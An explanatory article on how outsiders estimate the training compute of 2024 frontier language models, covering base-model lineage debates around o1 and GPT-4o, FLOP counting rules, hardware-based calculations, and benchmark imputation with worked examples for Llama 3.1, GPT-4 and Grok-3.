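# Training Compute of 2024's Frontier Language Models, and What a Release Date Reveals About the Base Model

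## Base models, training compute and the question about release dates

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. For large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, it has been one of the better rough guides to a model's capability, but by 2024 the leading companies no longer published it. Outsiders estimated it instead, partly from release dates, because a model released in May 2024 had presumably been trained on the chips its developer was running in the months before. Release dates can mislead, though, because companies often train one large network, the base model, and then release several products made from it over the following year or longer.

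### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number, called a weight or parameter. A model is more or less just these numbers and the layout of the network. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more likely. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. A bigger network needs more arithmetic for each token, so training compute grows with both the size of the network and the amount of text.

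Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than the total operations used in training.) The totals are large, so people write them with an exponent, where 1e26 means 1 followed by 26 zeros and 4e26 is four times as much. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 1e27 operations with 30 million laptop-years, so an ordinary laptop would need about three million years for 1e26.

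Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, put GPT-3 (May 2020) at 3e23 FLOP, GPT-4 (March 2023) at 2e25 and Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023) at 5e25. The same 2024 analysis found that compute at the frontier had been growing four- to fivefold a year. This trend makes a release date look informative about a model's training compute. Extending GPT-4's figure at that pace for 14 months, to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024, gives between 1e26 and 1.3e26 FLOP. But the trend describes the largest models in the field, and a company can release a model that doesn't follow it.

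The total also depends on which operations are counted. Estimates usually cover only the final training run and leave out experiments and failed attempts. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 sets a threshold of 1e26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A product's legal total therefore includes the compute used to train its base model.

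### From base model to product

Pretraining is the long phase of training a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is the base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not been specifically trained as an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on selected examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the training process rewards the better ones based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks.

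Developers now often add a stage between pretraining and post-training, which they call mid-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition and repeats a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase with less data than pretraining and more than post-training, typically with a larger share of code, mathematics and instructions.

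The big companies do not publish the details of these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fully describes how the institute trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a cluster of H100s, Nvidia's standard training chip in 2024.

| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Training material | Time and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 9.5 days on 512 chips, then 35 days on 1,024 |
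| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two parallel runs | About 1.5 days, 512 chips per run |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | About 1 day on 1,024 chips |
| Post-training | Example answers, preference pairs, problems for reinforcement learning | About 9 days, including repeated trials |
| More reinforcement learning after the first release | Problems for reinforcement learning | 21 days on 224 chips |

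The first row of the table accounts for most of the computation. The team made a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, and later a chat model from this one base. The training in the last row produced Olmo 3.1 Think, a stronger model with a later date and a higher version number, from the same base. Someone who knew only the names and dates could easily have mistaken it for a newly pretrained network.

Even in this well-documented case, it is a little unclear what counts as the base model. The mid-training data already included instructions and worked reasoning, and Ettinger and colleagues used "Base" for the network after mid-training and the long-context stage. A stricter usage would limit the term to the network at the end of pretraining. Product names add to the ambiguity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface,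 web access and filters. Developers also often keep fine-tuning after deployment, so one product name can refer to different weights over time.

### The argument of November 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview, its first "reasoning model", that September. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In November, the LessWrong forum post *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) argued that o1-preview's results should make people expect more from language models. The model solved 52.8 percent of the problems in a block-stacking puzzle with disguised wording, while earlier models had solved under 5 percent. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, it scored 21.2 percent, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o. The post put the chance that language models on their own would reach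 the ARC prize mark of 85 percent before hybrid methods did at 20 percent, up from 10 percent, mostly because the full o1, still unreleased, might already be close.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum, answered that o1 was probably still derived from the base model of GPT-4o or its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, and that this base model was probably trained with at most 1e26 FLOP. A new cluster of 100,000 H100s could train models with 4e26 FLOP or more, and he expected OpenAI's next model at that scale early in 2025. On this view, the step from o1-preview to o1 might well matter less than the step to a larger base model.

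Nesov qualified his premise in a footnote, writing that a fixed amount of compute was "not obviously the correct assumption". Newer learning-rate schedules, which set the size of each weight update, might make it practical to resume pretraining on an existing model, and a developer can also train on repeated data. So GPT-4o's release in May did not show that its base model had stayed the same since, or that every later improvement came from post-training. Nesov also equated 1e26 FLOP with about three months on 30,000 H100s, or about $140 million.

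The footnote weakens the main comment more than its tone suggests. The 1e26 ceiling is based on the hardware available before 2024, when there was probably no training cluster larger than about 30,000 H100s. If OpenAI kept training the base model through the summer, that ceiling applies to an earlier version than the one o1 started from, so the figure might be wrong, though the claim about ancestry would still hold.

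One commenter accepted the general point but doubted that "based on 4o" set a strong limit. OpenAI might have taken a snapshot of GPT-4o's base, pretrained it further and then applied any amount of reinforcement learning, and the result would hardly be the same model. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that performance gets worse when post-training pushes a model's behaviour too far from that of its base, so o1 should be about as smart as the base and only better at "packaging its intelligence into relevant long reasoning traces". Someone replied that this assumes o1's training resembled reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method for making chatbots agreeable, and that it was unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI knew enough to say so.

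Later evidence partly supports those who doubt the packaging view, which holds that the base fixes what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that the new reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. The estimate is rough and varies with the benchmark, but a saving of that size is hard to reconcile with the packaging view. A defender of that view could still answer that benchmarks mostly measure the packaging.

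Participants in the discussion also disagreed about GPT-4o. One thought it was a distilled version of GPT-4, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate it. Another replied that 1e26 FLOP of training compute, five times the estimate for the original GPT-4, seemed possible, and that GPT-4o's low price was not evidence against this, because the cost of running a model depends on its size and shape, not on how much compute was used to train it.

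In early 2025, *What is o3's base model?* argued that o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, was also built on GPT-4o. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* reports that OpenAI has never confirmed this lineage, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis believes o1, o3 and even GPT-5 use base models from the GPT-4o era.

### Lineage, compute and age

Part of the difficulty in the thread is that "what is o1's base model?" runs several questions together. A release date might be evidence about any of these:

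1. Lineage: which weights did the developer start from when it made this system?
2. Compute: how many operations did it take to produce those weights?
3. Age: when did the pretraining happen, and how recent is the text in it?

A later release date does not necessarily mean a new base model, and neither necessarily means more training compute. Olmo 3.1 Think has a recent release date but builds on an older base model. GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5 but, by Epoch AI's estimate, took less training compute. A developer could also train a new base model from scratch with about as much compute as the old one.

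Continued pretraining, the possibility in Nesov's footnote, makes each question harder to answer with a single value. The system would be built on GPT-4o's base model but wouldn't have exactly the same weights. Its compute would be the original run plus any later training, and its age would be a range. Synthetic data also complicates the compute question. Epoch AI asks whether a model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model that wrote training text for it. There is no settled convention, and that alone could make two honest estimates of the same model differ.

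### Two senses of "the same base model"

The word "same" is also ambiguous. Having the same base can mean literally that two products descend from one set of weights, or more loosely that their bases have the same size and training recipe, though the developer ran that recipe twice.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test of how far these differ. It compares ten training runs of small language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs used the same text collection, code and settings, and differed only in their random seeds, which determined the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches. Accuracy at a given size was generally consistent across runs, except for two 410-million-parameter models whose error had spiked suddenly during training. Agreement on individual multiple-choice questions was much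 weaker. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5.

So networks trained with the same recipe get similar scores but still disagree on many individual answers. These models are tiny by current standards, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a frontier model. Still, it seems fairly safe to conclude that similar benchmark totals are weak evidence of shared weights, and that establishing lineage requires a more detailed comparison.

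Nesov's comment used both senses without separating them. "Derivative of GPT-4o's base model" is a claim about particular weights, but the comparison between 1e26 and 4e26 requires only the looser sense. If OpenAI had pretrained a new network of GPT-4o's size on newer text and built o1 from it, he would have been wrong that o1 derived from GPT-4o's base model, but his point about the larger cluster would still have held.

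### Why forecasters care

If a model improved because its base model was larger, that suggests more chips will bring similar improvements. If it improved through post-training on an old base, the gains from a larger base may be still to come. According to another comment in the LessWrong thread, two years at about the same scale is no evidence that scale has stopped helping, because nobody had yet tried significantly more compute.

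A less optimistic reading is that post-training was easy to expand because it started so small, at around a hundredth of pretraining compute by Epoch AI's figures. Such growth soon reaches the limits of the total compute budget. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not sustain their pace for more than a year or two, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

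Forecasters disagree about what a slowdown in pretraining would mean for AI timelines. One view in *How to update if pre-training is dead* is that anyone who expected human-level AI soon mainly because of pretraining, and who now thinks pretraining has stalled, should expect it considerably later. Another view there is that pretraining only has to go far enough for base models plus reinforcement learning to automate AI research. Larger training runs did follow. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) reported that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips, in the company's biggest training run up to then.

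## Compute calculated from model size, data and hardware

To estimate GPT-6 Astra's training compute from the 100,000 chips behind it, an outsider would also have to know how fast the chips are, how much of that speed the run achieved and how long it lasted. Another method counts the operations from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, covers both. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because a hardware estimate usually involves a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

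### Counting the operations

For most language models a single multiplication is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and the 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, gives the derivation. When the network processes a token, it multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. This takes four operations per weight, because at every layer the algorithm calculates how the error depends on the weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and the previous layer needs the second result. Updating the weights adds almost nothing, since it happens only once per batch, and a batch can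 hold millions of tokens. If the developer repeats some of the data, the repeats count as extra tokens.

The rule leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that compares each token with the ones before it. That compute grows with the context, the length of text the model handles at once. *CWM* gives the extra compute per token as 6 × context length × layer width × number of layers. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, has 126 layers with a width of 16,384, and Meta did most of its pretraining with a context of 8,192 tokens. At that length, attention adds about 4 percent to the total. At 131,072 tokens it would add about 67 percent, so the rule gives a serious underestimate only for training on very long texts.

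Estimates differ partly because sources count operations differently. A source that counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation will report half the usual total. Epoch AI counts them as two, as chip makers do. Some training software also discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) includes an extra forward pass for this, which raises the factor of 6 to 8. The chips do perform these extra operations, but most estimates leave them out because they don't train the model any further.

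Mixture-of-experts models need a bigger correction. They contain many alternative blocks of weights, known as experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts aren't used for that token in either the forward or the backward pass, so the formula should include only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training-data selection, applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion tokens, its training compute comes to 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1e25, about 30 times too much, and would place a mid-sized run above GPT-4.

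Counting stored weights can also underestimate compute. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) studies looped models, which send each token through the same block several times and so use the same weights more than once. The paper still counts two operations per weight forward and four backward, but it includes every pass through the block. In both cases, compute depends on how often the network uses each weight, which the number of stored weights only approximates.

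### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method uses a different set of inputs:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

Peak speed is the maximum in the manufacturer's specifications. Nvidia gives 989 teraFLOP per second for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, where a teraFLOP is 1e12 operations. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for matrices in which many entries are zero, but ordinary training doesn't benefit from it. Utilization, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30 percent for large language models, and Epoch AI now treats 30 to 50 percent as typical.

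In one of Epoch AI's worked examples, OpenAI trained an image model for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). OpenAI did not state the number format or the utilization, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which has a peak of 125 teraFLOP per second on this chip, and 30 percent utilization. Multiplying the V100-days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak rate and the utilization gives 8.1e21 FLOP. Half of the inputs are assumptions, which is fairly normal for this method.

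### Llama 3.1 405B calculated both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to compare the methods. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.8e25 FLOP

This matches the total that Meta reported. Meta probably did the same multiplication, though, so the match is not much of a test.

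The hardware figures are a better one. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for this model. Meta used up to 16,384 chips at a time, and in the main configuration each achieved about 400 teraFLOP per second:

30.84e6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4e14 FLOP per second = 4.4e25 FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 17 percent higher than the operation count. Part of the difference is lost time. Meta reported only that more than 90 percent of the elapsed time went to useful training, and at exactly 90 percent the hardware estimate falls to 4.0e25. The operation count is also probably a little low, because Meta appears to have trained on about 800 billion tokens beyond the 15.6 trillion in a later stage that lengthened the context. Including them raises the count to 4.0e25, and including attention could bring it to 4.3e25 at most. So the two methods agree to within about 10 percent when the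 developer discloses everything, which is far more precise than any argument about frontier models requires.

An outsider with only some of these details would make a less accurate estimate. Meta's paper describes 466 interruptions over a 54-day period of pretraining, but the hours on the model card come to about 78 days at 16,384 chips. Anyone who mistook the 54 days for the whole run would calculate about 2.8e25, more than a quarter below the reported total. Utilization figures can also mislead. Meta measured 38 to 43 percent while training was running, but dividing 3.8e25 by the peak capacity of all the H100-hours gives only 35 percent. The lower figure is the right one for someone who knows only the total hours.

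### GPT-4 and Grok-3

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or the amount of its training data. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, reported for SemiAnalysis that the model has more than a trillion parameters and uses only some of them for each token. Training compute can't be calculated from that total without also knowing the share of parameters used for each token and the number of training tokens.

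The usual estimate therefore comes from hardware. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2.15e25 FLOP, based on roughly 20,000 A100s (the generation before the H100) running for 90 to 100 days. By its figures, the cluster peaked at 6.28e18 FLOP per second, so the total implies a utilization of 40 to 44 percent. If utilization could have been anywhere from 30 to 50 percent, the same hardware and training time give 1.5e25 to 2.7e25 FLOP.

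Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, also calculated from hardware and duration, and marks the figure as low-precision. Its documentation goes further, using GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, with a 90 percent interval that extends a factor of 31 in each direction. The upper end seems too high, since 6.5e26 FLOP would have taken about 30 times the reported cluster for the same three months. But there is good reason for caution, because the inputs are second-hand and the calculation can't show whether the reported number of chips is wrong. The agreement between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI is also weaker support than it appears, because both may depend on the same leaks.

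The evidence for Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, is more public but not much more consistent. Epoch AI estimates 4.6e26 FLOP from training time, available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk, and labels the estimate high-precision. Musk said that pretraining took ten times the compute of Grok-2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI estimates 3.0e25 FLOP for Grok-2, so his remark implies 3e26 for Grok-3.

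The hardware is consistent with both estimates. Tom's Hardware inferred from the timing that xAI trained Grok-3 on its Colossus cluster in Memphis, with about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that many chips would need 88 days for 3e26 FLOP and 135 days for 4.6e26. Both durations are plausible. R&D World reported that xAI later doubled the cluster, and if some of the new chips joined the run, the larger total would have taken less time. The second digit of 4.6e26 therefore seems less certain than the label "high-precision" implies. Grok-3 very likely still passed 1e26 FLOP, because the original cluster would have reached that in about a month. It was the first model above that threshold in Epoch AI's data.

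### How each input changes the result

The table starts from 100,000 H100s running for 100 days with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization. Each later row changes one thing, except the 8-bit row, which also uses that format's lower utilization. All the totals are calculated from Nvidia's peak speeds.

| Change to the starting case | Training compute |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4e26 FLOP |
| Utilization of 30 percent | 2.6e26 FLOP |
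| Utilization of 50 percent | 4.3e26 FLOP |
| 8-bit numbers at 35 percent utilization | 6.0e26 FLOP |
| 270 days of training | 9.2e26 FLOP |
| 30,000 chips | 1.0e26 FLOP |

The hardware estimate also depends on number format, which is easy to overlook. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8. An H100 can perform up to 1,979 teraFLOP per second in FP8, twice its BF16 peak. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that AI companies were reaching up to 35 percent utilization with FP8 and 40 percent with 16-bit numbers on very large runs. At those rates, FP8 yields about 1.75 times as many operations per second. Epoch AI counts operations the same way whatever their precision, so a developer training in FP8 can have a considerably higher total than one using BF16 on an identical cluster and schedule, although each operation is less precise.

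Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, show how much the assumed number format can matter. Epoch estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, a figure scaled up from Grok-3, and warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. It estimates total training compute at about 5e26 FLOP. Together, these estimates imply a utilization of 57 percent if the hardware's peak is for BF16, which would be unusually high, or 29 percent if it is for FP8, which would be a little low. xAI may have mixed the formats, or one of the estimates may be off.

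Utilization varies less, but it tends to fall as clusters grow. More chips mean more failures, and in ordinary training one failure holds up all the other chips. Patel and Nishball calculated that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a new 100,000-chip cluster would have its first failure within half an hour. Developers can limit the lost time with spare machines and fast recovery, so 40 percent utilization is still possible at that size with good engineering.

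Duration has the widest range in principle, because a developer can always keep training, but a very long run locks in old chips and methods while better ones keep arriving. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. The 270-day row is close to that limit. Errors in chip count and duration multiply. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI considered 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, and the highest combination gives 4.6 times as many chip-days as the lowest.

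### Hardware as a ceiling

When a developer discloses nothing about a run, the same formula can still give an upper limit. Nesov used this approach to set a limit of 1e26 FLOP for GPT-4o's base model, based on the largest clusters known before 2024, which had about 30,000 H100s. In BF16 at 40 percent utilization, such a cluster performs 9.2e25 FLOP in 90 days and 1.2e26 in 120.

Company disclosures are consistent with that cluster size. Meta had a cluster of about 24,000 H100s for Llama 3, and Patel and Nishball describe an earlier Meta design for up to 32,000. The ceiling could be higher, though. FP8 training at 35 percent utilization would raise the 120-day total to 2.2e26, and the largest known cluster may not have been the largest in existence. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 systems, which it estimates make up only 10 to 20 percent of the world's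 AI supercomputer capacity. Its coverage is better for the 25 largest training runs, but it still includes only about half of the systems used for them.

A company could also spread a run over several sites, but that was difficult in 2023 and early 2024, so it probably matters less for GPT-4o than the number format does. Given these doubts, the hardware evidence supports "about 1e26, possibly 2e26" better than a hard limit at 1e26.

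A ceiling also gives no lower limit, because a developer may not use all its chips to train one model. Meta used only about 16,000 of its 24,000 chips to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024 that OpenAI had acquired more compute but had mostly used it for smaller models that were cheaper to run, including GPT-4o. If they were right, GPT-4o's training compute could be well under 1e26 FLOP, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP from benchmark scores.

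The maximum feasible training compute rose quickly during 2024. In June, Patel and Nishball described several companies racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 chips. According to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), the leading clusters had reached 100,000 chips by September, and companies were planning more than 300,000 for 2025. xAI built the first 100,000-chip phase of Colossus in about 122 days. A cluster of that size can complete a run of 3e26 to 6e26 FLOP in about 100 days, but the model can be released only after the cluster is working, the run has finished and the developer has done the post-training. GPT-4o came out too early to have been trained on one. Hardware alone doesn't show whether a model released at the end of 2024 was, because the new clusters existed by then but a full run on them would barely have had time to finish.

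### The scale of 2024 compared with 2026

By 2026, a run of 1e26 FLOP was no longer near the frontier. Outside estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are around 1e27 FLOP, about 26 times Llama 3.1 405B and nearly 50 times GPT-4. They rest on weaker evidence than the GPT-4 estimate because nobody has reported which cluster either company used. The estimates start from each company's total electric power in late 2025 and assume that about 300 megawatts of it went to one run. That is enough to power roughly 200,000 H100s or about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Three months of FP8 training at 40 percent utilization would give a little over 1.2e27 FLOP.

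As a rough check on the operation count, a run of 1e27 FLOP would suit a model with about 1.2 trillion active parameters and 140 trillion training tokens, if the best ratio for such a model is 120 tokens per active parameter. That ratio is uncertain, but the resulting numbers are large without being absurd. Epoch AI is more conservative and in 2026 still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Its listing is compatible with the outside estimates, since a larger run might not have enough public evidence to enter the database.

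For GPT-6 Astra there is at least a statement about hardware. According to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, the figure of more than 100,000 chips came from Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, who placed them at the company's Stargate site in Texas. The report gives neither the type of chip nor the length of the run. The chips were probably from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, which is about 2.5 times as fast in the same format. On that assumption, 100,000 of them would produce:

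- 8e26 FLOP in 90 days with BF16 at 40 percent utilization
- 1.8e27 FLOP in 120 days with FP8 at 35 percent utilization

This range is a calculation, and OpenAI has not confirmed a total. If the chips were H100s instead, the same two cases would give 3e26 and 7e26. "More than 100,000" could also mean many more, and a longer run would raise the total.

Even the Blackwell range is below the long-term trend, which Epoch AI now estimates at about fivefold growth a year, with a range of four- to sixfold. Extending GPT-4's 2.1e25 at the fivefold rate from March 2023 to September 2026 gives about 6e27, and even fourfold growth gives 2.7e27. Part of the gap could be reinforcement learning, which Clark's figure for pretraining doesn't cover. Pretraining runs may also have grown more slowly than the trend. The chip count alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

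Shortage of hardware is a less convincing explanation. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4, or about 1.5e27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If GPT-6 Astra used 100,000 Blackwell chips, its pretraining took up only about 15 percent of that. In early 2024, researchers could still estimate the compute of a company's latest model to within a factor of a few from its largest cluster. By 2026, companies used most of their hardware for other work, so total hardware is a much weaker guide to the compute of any single run.

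## Compute inferred from benchmark scores and company remarks

For GPT-4 and Grok-3, outsiders had reports of how many chips the developer used and roughly for how long. For most other closed models of 2024, they had no such reports and no figures for parameters or training tokens. They did have benchmark scores and occasional remarks from executives. They can estimate compute from either, but with a large error.

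### From a test score to a compute estimate

Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute with a method called benchmark imputation. It collects models' scores on tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute to the models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the score of a model whose compute is unknown. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks, which limits the influence of any one odd result.

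The curve is a sigmoid, which looks like a stretched S. Very weak models score about as well as guessing, which on a four-option test means 25 percent. Very capable ones level off near the top, sometimes short of 100 percent because the benchmark itself contains errors, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes. One way to write such a curve is:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k × (log C − m)))

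Here C is the training compute, log is the base-10 logarithm, m is log C at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. Compute is imputed by solving the equation for C.

Compute estimates are less reliable near the top of a benchmark's range, where the curve flattens. On an invented benchmark with a floor of 25 percent, a ceiling of 95 percent, a midpoint at 1e25 FLOP and k equal to 4, a score of 60 percent corresponds to 1e25 FLOP, and a score of 62 percent raises the estimate by only 7 percent. Increasing the score from 92 to 94 percent almost doubles the estimate, from 6.0e25 to 1.1e26 FLOP, and a change in the prompt could easily cause a two-point difference.

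Developers also keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to old models would overestimate the compute a newer one needed. Epoch AI therefore fitted a curve to Meta's Llama 3 models alone, and kept only reference models that scored at least as well as this curve predicts for their compute. It thought GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were probably more efficient than Llama 3.

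Nobody knows exactly how fast efficiency improves. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year, while a paper his team published in 2020 had suggested 1.68-fold. At the faster rate, a model one year newer than the reference models would appear to have used four times its real compute. For this reason, Epoch AI gave no imputed figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

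It also leaves out reasoning models such as o1 and o3. They do a lot of extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without extra training, so a curve for ordinary models may not apply to them. Their reinforcement learning would also distort the result. If it lets a developer get the same performance from a tenth of the pretraining, as Epoch AI estimated when comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5, imputation could overstate a reasoning model's compute by roughly a factor of ten. Epoch AI lists o1 and o3 only as probably above 1e25 FLOP.

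### How far off the estimates are

To test the method, Epoch AI held back models with known compute, refitted the curves without them and estimated their compute from their scores. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6e25 FLOP, about a third below the true figure of 3.8e25. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24 FLOP, 4.6 times the true figure of 1.0e24. The method would overestimate compute for a model that was more efficient than the reference models, as DeepSeek-V2 may have been.

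In Epoch AI's seven published comparisons, five estimates were too high and two were too low. None of the held-back models used more than 3.8e25 FLOP, so the test does not directly measure accuracy near 1e26 FLOP, where the disputed models are.

An error of this size was tolerable for Epoch AI's purpose of listing models above 1e25 FLOP. The EU AI Act uses that threshold to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A model estimated at 4e25 FLOP is probably above the threshold even if the estimate is off by a factor of two or three. But imputation alone is barely precise enough to distinguish 4e25 from 1e26, which differ by only a factor of 2.5.

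### The estimates for the closed models of 2024

These are the main figures on Epoch AI's list, with Epoch's labels. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the first version of GPT-4 Turbo date from late 2023, and the other models came out in 2024.

| Model | Training compute | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 FLOP | Low-precision | Scores combined with known hardware details |
| GPT-4o | 3.8e25 FLOP | Low-precision | Scores |
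| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 FLOP | Low-precision | Scores, alongside Amodei's remark on cost |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2e25 FLOP | Low-precision | Scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6e25 FLOP | Low-precision | Scores |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6e25 FLOP | Low-precision | Scores, and a known similarity to GPT-4's compute |

Epoch AI has not revised these figures or given a numerical range for "low-precision". In its larger database, it labels a record "confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 30. Low-precision presumably corresponds roughly to "likely". The leave-one-out test is a more useful guide. A factor of 2.2 either way puts GPT-4o between 1.7e25 and 8.4e25 FLOP, and a factor of 5 extends the upper end to 1.9e26.

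The order of the models in the table is uncertain. Epoch AI also publishes a capabilities index, which gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2, Claude 3 Opus 126.5, GPT-4 Turbo 127.6 and GPT-4o 128.8. The uncertainty interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which includes the other three scores. The index combines around 40 benchmarks into one number per model, which Epoch AI concedes is an oversimplification. If that many benchmarks can't clearly separate GPT-4o from GPT-4, they can't support a precise ratio between the two models' training compute.

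Gemini 1.0 Ultra does have a second estimate for comparison. Nesov used reported numbers of Google's TPU chips to estimate 8e25 FLOP, 1.6 times Epoch AI's figure. A difference of that size is fairly ordinary for compute estimates like these.

Inferring compute from benchmark scores also risks circular reasoning. The figure for GPT-4o already assumes a relationship between scores and compute, so using it to check whether GPT-4o got better results from its compute than Llama 3.1 did would mostly reproduce that assumption. Epoch AI recommends excluding imputed figures from any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute.

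### What "a few $10M's" implies

Amodei's January 2025 essay responded to reports that DeepSeek had matched American models for a tiny fraction of the price. In it, he called Claude 3.5 Sonnet "a mid-sized model that cost a few $10M's to train" and declined to give an exact number. The software developer Simon Willison had not seen these details anywhere before.

Dividing a training cost by the price of an H100-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. Amodei gave only a vague dollar figure, so every other input is an assumption, including that the chips were H100s.

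| Assumption | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $40 million | $60 million | $80 million |
| Price per H100-hour | $4 | $2 | $2 |
| Number format | BF16 | BF16 | FP8 |
| Utilization | 30 percent | 40 percent | 35 percent |
| Training compute | 1.1e25 FLOP | 4.3e25 FLOP | 1.0e26 FLOP |

The cost, the price and the chips' effective speed each widen the range by about a factor of two, making it almost tenfold overall. Reading "a few" as two or three would lower every figure. It's also unclear whether Amodei meant only the final training run. If he included some of the failed attempts, the estimate would be lower still.

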